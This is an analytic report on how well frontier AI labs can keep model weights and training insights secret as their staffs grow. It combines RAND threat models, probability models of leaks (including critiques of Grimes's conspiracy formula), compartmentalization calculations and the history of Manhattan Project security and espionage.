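# Can Frontier AI Labs Keep Model Weights and Algorithmic Insights Secret as They Grow?

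## What AI labs must keep secret, and from whom

Frontier AI companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of their secrets matter more than their customer records or business plans, because a rival or government that obtained them could save years of work and a great deal of money. The first is a finished model's weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up the model. The second is algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to make such models. A leak occurs when someone unauthorized obtains any of this information, whether through theft, carelessness or an intentional disclosure.

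Frontier AI labs are hiring quickly. A group of a hundred people who all know each other can keep some secrets that a company of several thousand probably cannot. How much harder secrecy becomes depends on what the secret is, who wants it, and how many employees have access to it.

### Weights

A large language model predicts the next piece of text by converting the text it is given into numbers and combining them arithmetically with billions of stored numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs through enormous quantities of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to each weight to improve the predictions. What the model has learned by the end of training is stored only in the weights.

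A copied weights file gives its holder a working model at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The developers also needed the data and the research behind the training. A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture (the plan of which calculations happen in which order) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the file, and RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These prices are two years old, but the problem comes from the enormous gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one. The thief can also run the model without the maker's restrictions or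 monitoring.

Frontier model weights take up terabytes of storage, and one terabyte takes more than two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which gives a monitoring system time to detect a theft. Many employees use the model every day, but few need to read the file itself because they only send text and get text back. The company can therefore put the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. However, customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the company cannot keep the weights only on machines with no network connection.

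### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND follow-up to the work on weights. It defines an insight as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, and sorts insights by the stage at which a developer applies them.

The transformer, a network design that lets a model relate every part of a text to every other part, is an example from the training stage. After training, developers refine the model's behavior, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the main model then trains to produce answers that score well. Quantization is a typical insight from deployment, the stage when the model serves customers. Engineers round the weights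 to fewer digits so that the model fits in less memory and costs less to run. All three techniques are now public, and labs guard the next ones of the same sort. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not count raw training data or model weights as algorithmic insights. They also exclude general textbook knowledge, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

Stolen weights lose value from the day of the theft as better models overtake them, while an algorithmic insight improves every model its holder goes on to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a thief who obtained the core of RLHF before its inventors published it would have had no product to run, but would have had an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models.

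A training recipe is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese lab known for its economy, needed expensive hardware. It reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model, but analysts estimate that it has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A thief without resources on that scale would have to sell the recipe to someone who has them. But a small team can often cheaply apply stolen techniques for refining or deploying a finished model to one that anyone may download.

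Insights are also much harder to keep track of than weights, because the same recipe may exist in code, a planning document, slides for executives and the memories of a dozen people. Some insights are too long to memorize, such as a custom training system, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But size is not a reliable guide to value. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The two kinds of secret also overlap somewhat, because whoever gets the weights can work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

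### How a secret gets out

In 2024, RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights. Six of the 44 are new, mainly because people can pass on an insight in conversation, which they can't do with a terabyte of weights. In practice, attackers usually combine several methods.

Outside attackers can steal secrets by exploiting software that the company has not updated, tricking an employee out of a password, or finding a second copy on a less guarded machine. These attacks can be cheap. RAND pointed to a commercially available $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

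Insiders are employees, contractors and anyone else with legitimate access, so they can take secrets without breaking in. A disgruntled insider may act alone. An intelligence service may recruit an insider through bribery, extortion or seduction, or have its own agent apply for a job. Others leak secrets by accident. A researcher may say slightly too much at a conference, or work on a train where a stranger can read the screen. Internal AI tools create a newer risk of accidental disclosure, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase can show one team's method to a member of another.

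The twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted around a single workshop in May 2025 ranked these human routes as their highest concern. That ranking is based on judgment rather than data on actual losses. Still, the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed for the earlier work on weights also converged on insiders as a significant source of risk.

A company can disable a former employee's account but cannot take back the ideas they remember. The workshop experts rated former staff as a feasible route even for the weakest class of attacker.

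Attackers can also reach a lab's secrets through its suppliers. A lab rents data centers, buys equipment and builds on open-source code that outsiders maintain. An attacker can corrupt any of these or target a vendor who already holds the information. Some suppliers are also competitors. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which also invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it.

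A developer can copy a good deal of a model without breaking into the company's systems or taking the weights. In distillation, the developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the old one's abilities. According to Fried, Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms or policies, and some outside experts attribute much of that to distillation. The figure covers violations of every kind, so it is best read as an upper limit on the distillation Anthropic has detected. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so even 5% over nine months comes to more than $800 million.

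Finally, someone else may discover the same insight independently. No security measure prevents this, and it ends the insight's value just as theft does.

### Five grades of attacker

Calling something "secure" means little without saying who might attack it, because defenses that stop an amateur may not slow an intelligence agency. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and later work on algorithmic insights uses the same scale. Each grade describes a single operation, and the numbers are rough upper limits.

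| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
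| OC4 | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

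OC3 is an odd category because it puts a lone employee beside a criminal gang. RAND groups them because stopping either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A lab that can fend off every amateur and freelance hacker may therefore still lose its secrets to one senior researcher with a grudge.

The risk to a lab depends on how often it is attacked as well as how capable the attackers are. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation could carry out a given method of attack, so a lab that attracts many attempts faces a higher risk than any one score indicates. The experts also agreed much less about the upper two grades, which are the main national security concern, than about the lower three.

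### From whom, for how long, in what detail

Arguments about whether labs "can keep secrets" often go wrong because the two sides have different tasks in mind.

The public, commercial rivals and foreign states pose different threats, and a secret can be safe from one while another has had it for years. An intelligence agency that copies a lab's weights has good reason to keep quiet. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. A lack of news about a theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Commercial rivals already have the chips and the staff, so a passing remark may be all they need. Members of the public can do nothing with a hint about training methods, but could use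 weights posted online if they had the hardware to run them.

How long a secret must be kept changes the task just as much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for the time an insight stays useful, which ends when something better replaces it or others discover it independently. Some innovations give an edge for only weeks, others perhaps for years. A lab that wants a six-month lead over its competitors can tolerate a risk of leaks that would be unacceptable to a government trying to keep a capability out of foreign hands for a decade.

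Leaks also differ in how much detail they reveal. An outsider might learn that a new technique exists, roughly how it works, or the complete recipe with all its settings. The fact that a technique works often becomes public on the day of release. For example, anyone using a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, can see the general idea. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. A leak is fatal if it ends the value of the secret by itself. The line between fatal and partial leaks is fairly sharp for weights, because part of the file is not a working model, but blurry for insights, because a skilled team may reconstruct the rest from a fragment. Whether a leaked insight is fatal therefore depends on who receives it.

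### Growing staffs and the number who know

Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes, which cited the company's registration filing. Its headcount therefore doubled about every eight and a half months on average. Pasricha wrote in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, that Anthropic had earlier grown from 85 to 300 people in one year, apparently 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. The evidence for OpenAI's more recent growth is thinner. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, a weak source, mentions only a plan to roughly double to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026.

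Headcount is a poor measure of how many people know a given secret, partly because many employees don't need to know it. Salespeople and payroll clerks don't need to know how the next model is trained, and very few people at the company need to be able to copy the weights. Algorithmic insights usually have to be shared more widely, because the researchers who devise a technique must explain it to the engineers who make it run efficiently and sometimes to the staff who maintain the machines.

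In another respect, headcount is too low, because it omits contractors, suppliers and invited outsiders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four independent organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the company's models and safeguards, with a secure on-site environment for the work. Headcount also omits former employees, who still know the methods they learned at the lab.

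How much growth endangers a secret therefore depends on how the company divides up its knowledge. If one in ten Anthropic employees had to know a particular method, the number who knew it would have grown from 94 at the end of 2024 to 530 by September 2026, not counting anyone who had left. If the company had instead kept the method within a fixed team of 50, hiring another four thousand people for other teams would not have increased the number who knew it, though many more colleagues could have overheard it.

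## Probability models of leaks by team size, time and compartments

Each person who knows a secret has a small chance of leaking it each year. Elementary probability is enough to calculate how these chances combine as a lab grows, but it is hard to find a believable figure for how often one person leaks.

### People, years and outside attack

Suppose that each person who knows a secret has the same chance, p, of causing a fatal leak in any one year, and that one person's leak has nothing to do with anyone else's. The chance that one person gets through a year without a fatal leak is then 1 − p. The chance that N people all get through t years is 1 − p multiplied by itself Nt times. When p is small, this is almost exactly exp(−pNt), where exp means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. So the chance of at least one fatal leak is

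1 − exp(−pNt)

The formula depends on people and years only through their product, the person-years of exposure. If p = 0.0001, or one chance in ten thousand per person per year, a team of 500 that keeps a secret for three years has 1,500 person-years of exposure and a 14% chance of a fatal leak. A team of 1,500 that needs the secret for only one year runs the same risk. At this value of p, a lab that will accept a 5% chance of losing the secret can allow about 513 person-years. It could tell 513 people a secret that must be kept for one year, or 51 people a secret that must be kept for ten.

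Growth uses up that allowance quickly. If the team starts at 500 and doubles every year, 4,000 people know the secret after three years. Total exposure is the area under the growth curve, 500 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2, or about 5,050 person-years, which raises the chance of a fatal leak to 40%. More than half of that exposure comes in the third year. If the team doubled every eight and a half months, as Anthropic's whole staff recently did, exposure would be about 9,100 person-years and the chance of a fatal leak would be 60%.

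N should include former employees. Suppose a fifth of a 500-person team leaves each year and the lab replaces them. After three years the team still has 500 people, but 800 know the secret. The exposure is 1,950 person-years instead of 1,500, and the chance of a fatal leak is 18%.

Employees are not all equally likely to leak, but the formula still works because the team's yearly risk depends only on the sum of the individual chances. That sum is 0.05 if 500 people each have a 0.0001 chance of leaking in a year, and also if 499 people have no chance of leaking and one has a 0.05 chance. A team with a low average can therefore include one person who poses a high risk.

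Attackers may also get in without help from anyone who knows the secret. Let h stand for the yearly rate of successful outside attacks. The chance of losing the secret becomes

1 − exp(−(pN + h)t)

h may rise somewhat with headcount, because a bigger company has more passwords to steal and more laptops to lose, but it need not rise with N, the number of people who know the secret. Keeping the team small reduces the risk less when h is large. With 500 people and p = 0.0001, pN is 0.05 a year. If h is also 0.05, the three-year risk is 26%, and halving the team cuts it to 20%. If h is 0.5, the risk is 81%, and halving the team cuts it only to 79%. Model weights are probably closer to the case where h is 0.5, because few employees need access to the file. For an insight that hundreds of researchers use every day, pN matters more.

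### Estimating p from exposed scandals

The best-known attempt to estimate p comes from the study of conspiracy theories. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether thousands of people could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer without anyone talking. He estimated p from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service tracked syphilis in Black men in Alabama and withheld penicillin even after doctors knew that it cured the disease. The third was misleading forensic testimony by examiners at the FBI's laboratory, which continued for years while their managers ignored a colleague's warnings.

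| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

Grimes estimated p by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each secret came out. For PRISM, this gives a yearly leak rate of about 12% for the whole group, which he divided among 30,000 people, the NSA's entire staff. He chose this headcount to make people look as discreet as possible, and for the same reason he generally used the longest duration he thought realistic where the start date was in doubt.

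He then used the lowest of the three values to calculate how many people could share a secret for a given time with no more than a 5% chance of exposure. The last column of the table below repeats his calculation with the FBI value, which he left out of his predictions because he wanted the best case for the conspirators.

| Years the secret must hold | Largest group, p = 0.00000409 | Largest group, p = 0.000245 |
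|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 20 | 628 | 10 |
| 30 | 418 | 7 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

The values of p used in the two columns differ by a factor of sixty, and the three cases don't show which value applies to a lab. If 5,000 people at a company know a secret that must hold for three years, Grimes's formula gives a 6% chance of a fatal leak with the low value of p and an 88% chance with the high value. Doubling the group to 10,000 at the low value raises the risk only to 11%, so the choice of p matters far more than the size of the group.

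The same uncertainty undermines Grimes's main conclusion that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable. A thousand people would have an even chance of keeping their secret for about 170 years at his lowest value of p, and for about three years at his highest.

The Noisy Channel's *The secret may be to keep fewer secrets* (2010), an earlier blog post by a technology worker whose former employer had suffered a series of leaks, works backwards from a company's chance of leaking a secret to each employee's. It assumes that a company of 20,000 has a 99% chance of leaking any given secret, which implies that each employee's chance of leaking it is slightly less than 1 in 4,000. At that rate, a company of 900 leaks the secret less than 20% of the time, and one of 90 only 2% of the time. The per-employee figure is close to Grimes's FBI estimate but does not confirm it, because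 the post assumes the 99% without measuring it and its calculation covers the whole life of a secret, not one year.

### Two faults in the formula

Grimes's formula differs slightly from the basic one. Where the basic model has pN, he has 1 − (1 − p)^N:

1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Ross's derivation in *Can You Keep a Secret?* starts from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare, independent event happens in a given period. If the expected number of leaks is λ, the chance of no leak is exp(−λ). Over t years, λ should be pNt. The trouble comes from the step that uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as the expected number of leaks per year. It is actually the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it can't exceed one, however many leaks are expected.

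For small groups, the two yearly rates are nearly identical. With 5,000 people and the low p, they are 0.0202 and 0.0205. But for huge groups, Grimes's formula caps the yearly rate at one, so the chance of exposure after t years cannot exceed 1 − exp(−t). That limit is 63% after one year and 95% after three, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret. Grimes reported that a cancer-cure conspiracy among 714,000 drug company employees would reach a 95% chance of exposure after 3.17 years. Without the cap, it would take about one year.

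His later paper shows the problem more clearly, because changing the unit of time changes the model's answer, which should not happen in a sound model. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used essentially the same best-case p but measured time in weeks, which caps leaks at one per week instead of one per year. For a conspiracy of about 2.1 million telecoms workers, he found a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. The 2016 version, with time in years, would give about 156 weeks for the same people and the same p.

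For an AI lab, the cap matters only when pN approaches one leak a year, as it does with 5,000 people and the FBI value. In that case, the uncapped formula gives a 97% probability of a leak over three years, compared with 88% with the cap.

Grimes did correct a different error. His 2016 paper also modelled groups that shrink as members die or disappear. For these, he put the number of people remaining at time t into a formula that holds only for groups of constant size. In his example, 5,000 people start out with p = 0.000005, and half of those remaining drop out every ten years. The calculated chance that someone had exposed the secret rose to 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, the reader nmrqip (2016) compared this to dead patients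 coming back to life.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the constant rate with an integral that adds up the risk over time, based on how many people know the secret at each moment. The corrected curves never fall, and in the example the risk levels off at about 30%. The change did not affect his main results, because they assumed a group of constant size. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, an article for the magazine Little Atoms, Robbins (2017) agreed that the mistake did not much affect the conclusions, but considered the remaining model a standard probability curve with improbable numbers in it.

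The integral is also the right method for a growing lab, where the original mistake would overstate the risk. In the doubling example, 4,000 people know the secret at the end of the third year. Treating the group as if it had been that size all along would give 12,000 person-years instead of 5,050, and a 70% risk instead of 40%.

### Whether three scandals can tell us about p

Critics have mostly attacked the data, which better algebra can't fix. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes sampled only secrets that came out. Nobody knows how many secrets were kept, so the share that came out is also unknown. This would tend to make p too high. Grimes conceded that the bias might exist, but argued that his other assumptions lowered his estimate so much that the true p was probably higher. He added that even fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, had come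 to light quickly.

The largest of those other assumptions is the number of insiders. Not every NSA employee knew about PRISM, and Robbins thought the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. Grimes accepted that his counts were too high but said he chose them deliberately to find the lowest possible p. That is reasonable for a lower bound, but if only 300 people knew about PRISM, the same calculation gives p = 0.0004, which is a hundred times higher. The PRISM case gives a leak risk of about 12% a year for the whole agency, and p is roughly that figure divided by the number of insiders. A lab that multiplies Grimes's low p by its total headcount is counting the way he did, but it will badly underestimate its risk if it instead uses only the 200 people who know a training method.

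Dentith points out in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence* that a conspiracy may involve thousands of people of whom only a few know its purpose, so its size is a poor guide to how many could give it away. Dentith also argues that the three cases do not fit Grimes's model, because the people who exposed them were not conspirators. Snowden came across a program he had not designed, Peter Buxtun was a worried health official, and Frederic Whitehurst found the FBI's failings by checking other people's work. Hagen partly defends Grimes on this point, since all three worked for or within the institutions concerned and had access as a result. Hagen is right for a lab's purposes, because an employee who stumbles on a colleague's method can leak it just as well as its inventor. This is a reason to count everyone with access, not only those who work on the method.

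Hagen's objection that the three cases have little in common seems to me the most damaging to any general estimate of p. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals while the study was under way. The FBI scandal was low-level malpractice, whereas Snowden took extraordinary personal risks to reveal a program the state was determined to hide. A commenter in the same website discussion observed that one of the three values was more than fifty times the others, so no one could draw a general figure from them. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none. I agree, but these are too few and vary too much for a lab to base its plans on them.

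Hagen also disputes the length of the Tuskegee case. Grimes counted 25 years, starting in 1947, when withholding penicillin became indefensible. Hagen counts 40, because the deception began in 1932 and Hagen regards the study as unethical from the start. Using 40 years in Grimes's formula lowers p from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million, a small change compared with the sixtyfold spread among the cases. Hagen's further claim, that one secret of this size lasting 40 years proves the analysis invalid, is too strong. With Grimes's own low p, a group of 6,700 has about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret that long.

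A more useful objection is to Grimes's assumption that any leak ends the secret. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. These disclosures had little effect. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought proof. Such cases are an imperfect guide to leaks from AI labs, because the public may disbelieve a whistleblower who has no documents, but an engineer at a rival company can test a rumored training method by trying it.

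The motives also differ. All three of Grimes's leakers were publicly exposing what they saw as wrongdoing. Most training methods give employees no such reason to leak, but they are worth a great deal of money, and a buyer would want to keep the sale secret. The three scandals therefore don't show whether p for a lab would be lower than in these cases, because fewer people feel a duty to speak, or higher, because more people have something to gain.

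### When risk grows faster or slower than the group

In the basic model, the expected number of leaks per year is proportional to the number of people who know. J. Michael Steele, then a statistician at Princeton, published several elementary probability models of secrecy in *Models for Managing Secrets* (Management Science, 1989). In one of them, the likelihood of disclosure rises with the square of the number of people who know. The square most likely comes from counting pairs, because the paper's keywords include "clique communication model," and a clique in network mathematics is a group in which every member has a link to every other. Ten people make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950, and a thousand make 499,500.

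Counting pairs makes sense if secrets escape through communication, since a stranger may overhear any conversation and somebody may send any message to the wrong address. In a young lab where everyone talks to everyone, the tenth person to join creates nine new channels and the hundredth creates 99. But nobody talks regularly to a thousand colleagues. Once a company is large enough that each person deals with, say, 20 others, each newcomer adds about 20 channels however big the company becomes, and the risk grows linearly again. The square law therefore fits small, close-knit teams best and may overstate the risk for big companies.

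A linear model is the natural choice when leaks come from individual decisions, because a disgruntled researcher who copies a file or a researcher who takes a bribe does so regardless of how many colleagues know the same thing.

The rise can also be slower than linear. A foreign intelligence service that wants one informant may find a group of 50 nearly as good as a group of 500, because it can approach only a few people in either. Newcomers may learn only part of the method. People in a tight team may also keep quiet because their colleagues would soon hear of any indiscretion, which would make the square law less accurate in the groups it otherwise fits best.

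The estimated risk depends heavily on how the leak rate is assumed to grow with team size. A group of 100 people with a combined leak rate of 1% a year has a 3% risk of a leak over three years. If the group grows to 1,000, the three-year risk at that size is 26% if the rate rises in proportion to the number of people, 95% if it rises with the number of pairs, and 9% if it rises with the square root of the number of people.

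Risk can also grow faster than headcount if p rises with company size. The Noisy Channel argued that it probably does, because employees of a large company have less of a stake in its success and because high hiring standards are hard to maintain. If a lab grows tenfold and p doubles, pN rises twentyfold. According to the same post, telling fewer people may also raise p, because restricting information signals to employees that the company doesn't trust them, and those who then hear the secret through rumor may feel less bound to keep it. If a lab halves N but doubles p, pN stays the same.

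Ross observes that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to add members. By the same arithmetic, a lab could keep a secret among a few dozen people, if a few dozen are enough to use it.

### Dividing the secret

Compartmentalization can lower the risk without shrinking the company. Suppose 1,000 people work on a model, p is 0.001, and the secret must hold for three years. If all of them know the whole secret, the exposure is 3,000 person-years and the chance that the whole secret leaks is 95%.

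Suppose the lab splits the secret into ten parts and gives each to a separate group of 100 people. Each group has a 26% chance of leaking its part within three years. The chance that at least one part leaks is still 95%, because there are still 1,000 people and each is as likely to leak as before. But the chance that all ten parts leak is 0.26 to the tenth power, or about one in a million.

The benefit depends on how much of the secret a thief needs. The calculation below assumes that all the leaks reach the same recipient.

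| Parts the recipient needs | Chance that enough parts leak in three years |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 10 | 95% |
| Any 3 of 10 | 50% |
| Any 5 of 10 | 9% |
| All 10 | About 1 in a million |

Compartments best protect a secret that is useless until complete, such as a large training system whose parts depend on one another. They do little for an idea that could leak through a single overheard phone call, and such an idea belongs in the top row of the table. If different rivals each learn one or two parts and do not pool them, the secret is safer than the table suggests.

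Somebody usually has to see the whole design to make the parts work together. If ten people have access to everything, the chance that the entire secret leaks rises from one in a million to about 3% (30 person-years over three years, at p = 0.001), and those ten account for practically all of that risk. With 50 such people, the chance would be 14%. A lab assessing how well its compartments protect the complete secret should therefore first count the people with full access, including system administrators who do no research.

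The one-in-a-million figure also depends on the ten groups failing independently. Real groups share an employer, so a bitter round of layoffs or a public scandal could make people in every group more willing to talk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that p is ten times higher, at 0.01, for the whole three years. Each group would then have a 95% chance of leaking, and the chance that all ten leak would be 60%. Multiplying by the 5% chance of such a period gives a 3% risk of total loss, the same as from the ten people with full access. Smaller groups would still help. With 20 groups of 50, the chance that all of them leak during such a period falls below 1%.

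A shared computer network is worse, because one intrusion can open all the compartments. If the ten groups keep their work on the same system and outsiders break into it at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of losing everything that way is about 6% over three years. Adding the risk from the ten people who have full access brings the total to 9%. Dividing the secret into 20 or 100 parts would not reduce the 6%, because the intruder bypasses the groups. The lab would have to put the parts on separate systems, with separate administrators, for the division to protect against such an intrusion.

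## Secret programs of the Second World War and the Cold War

Governments have kept secrets in organizations far larger than any AI lab, and surviving records from a few of these organizations show who knew what and who gave it away. The fullest record comes from the Manhattan Project, the US Army program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The Army carefully limited what each worker knew, but the Soviet Union had the bomb's design before the first test.

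### Half a million hires

The Manhattan Project grew even faster than Anthropic has. According to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), it went from theory on paper in late 1942 to a peak of 125,310 employees 22 months later. The total number of people who worked on it was higher still. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of them came before the war ended, though some may have been the same people returning. Construction worker turnover averaged 20% a month at Hanford, Washington, where the project made plutonium, and 17% at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it enriched uranium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs, had a couple of thousand people at most.

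Turnover on that scale was less of a threat to the secret because very few workers knew it. Only project officials and top scientists understood what the work was for, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US government's National Counterintelligence Center, reports that most workers did not even know what their own plant made. Staff at one uranium plant received a plausible but false account of the process and the product. In 1944 officials briefed seven congressional leaders, who steered the money through committee while most members of Congress did not know what they were funding.

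### Dividing the work

People could have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and then only as much as they needed. Each small team worked on one phase and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. The Army applied the same principle to its suppliers. It broke up plant blueprints so that no one person could see much of the whole, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several firms.

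A written agreement of June 1943 limited what information Los Alamos could exchange with the Chicago laboratory that developed nuclear reactors. It listed the topics the two laboratories could discuss and the people who could discuss them. For the most sensitive matters, either Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss them in person.

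Inside Los Alamos the rules were looser. Oppenheimer persuaded General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, that the designers needed to talk to one another. Scientists with a white badge could attend a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's main problems, while most technicians could not. The laboratory therefore relied more on its fence, isolation and mail censors than on limiting what colleagues could discuss.

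Many scientists thought that the compartments elsewhere did serious damage. Leo Szilard, who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said nobody had put two and two together and realized that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a weapon, because "the two two's were in a different compartment." The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that working under the policy was like doing a very hard job with three hands tied behind one's back.

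Groves, however, believed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Neither he nor Szilard was neutral, and no one can test their claims. But James Franck, another physicist, also thought that the policy had wasted talent and precious time, and his testimony is more persuasive than Szilard's because he conceded that the officers had to be strict. Even half the delay that Szilard claimed would be comparable to the lower estimates of the time that spies saved the Soviet Union.

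### Leaks that did little harm

The Manhattan Project leaked often. In late 1944 Groves commissioned the official *Manhattan District History*, which the US Department of Energy has since released in full. Its volume on security records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Agents also corrected more than 1,200 breaches of document-handling rules.

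Most of the 1,500 cases involved careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South mentioned in sermons the devastating energy in a small amount of uranium-235. Investigators traced the phrase to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The head of Tennessee's draft service publicly mentioned secret work on a weapon that might end the war. A wartime newspaper report named the secret city in New Mexico, identified Oppenheimer as its director and hinted at explosives, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

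On August 9, 1945, the New York Times quoted the head of wartime censorship as calling the Manhattan Project the best-kept single secret of the war. But History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* cites Wellerstein's view that the Army's work on an atomic super-weapon had long been something of an open secret in Washington. Both descriptions can be true, because plenty of people knew that a weapon was coming, but almost none of them knew anything that would help to build it.

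The absence of publications also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program.

### What the spies passed on

Within days of Britain's 1941 decision to build an atomic bomb, a British civil servant told the Soviet Union about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In the United States, Army investigators and the FBI learned by February 1943 that communists at the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviet consulate in San Francisco, and in April 1944 they discovered a Soviet agent with contacts in the Chicago laboratory. But they learned only after the war about the spying at Los Alamos, which was the most useful to the Soviet Union. According to the Federation of American Scientists, one page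 of the project's official history, which the government released in 2014, praised the project's investigators and concluded that no substantial information had reached foreign spies.

Historians now know of four wartime spies at Los Alamos. A fifth, George Koval, worked at other sites.

| Spy | Access | What he passed on | Identified by investigators | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
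| Klaus Fuchs | Senior theoretical physicist with the British team | Detailed design of the plutonium bomb | 1949 | 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist on the plutonium bomb | An early account of the same design | 1950 | 1995 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Information on the explosive lenses and a piece of the trigger | 1950 | 1950 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician working on firing circuits | Bomb information, contents unknown | 1955 | 2019 |
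| George Koval | Army radiation safety officer at Oak Ridge and Dayton, Ohio | Production of polonium for the bomb's initiator | Mid-1950s inquiry | 2007 |

Fuchs did the most damage. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze the metal until a chain reaction begins. According to the Carnegie Corporation's (1995) summary of the historian David Holloway's work, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union key information on the method and a sketch of the bomb with its components and important dimensions. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* recounts that Fuchs handed plans to a courier, Harry Gold, at a bridge in Santa Fe in June 1945. Compartments could hardly have stopped this, because Fuchs had helped to work out the design. American codebreakers exposed him by deciphering wartime Soviet cables in the Venona project. He confessed in early 1950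 and identified Gold from a photograph, and Gold then led the FBI to Greenglass.

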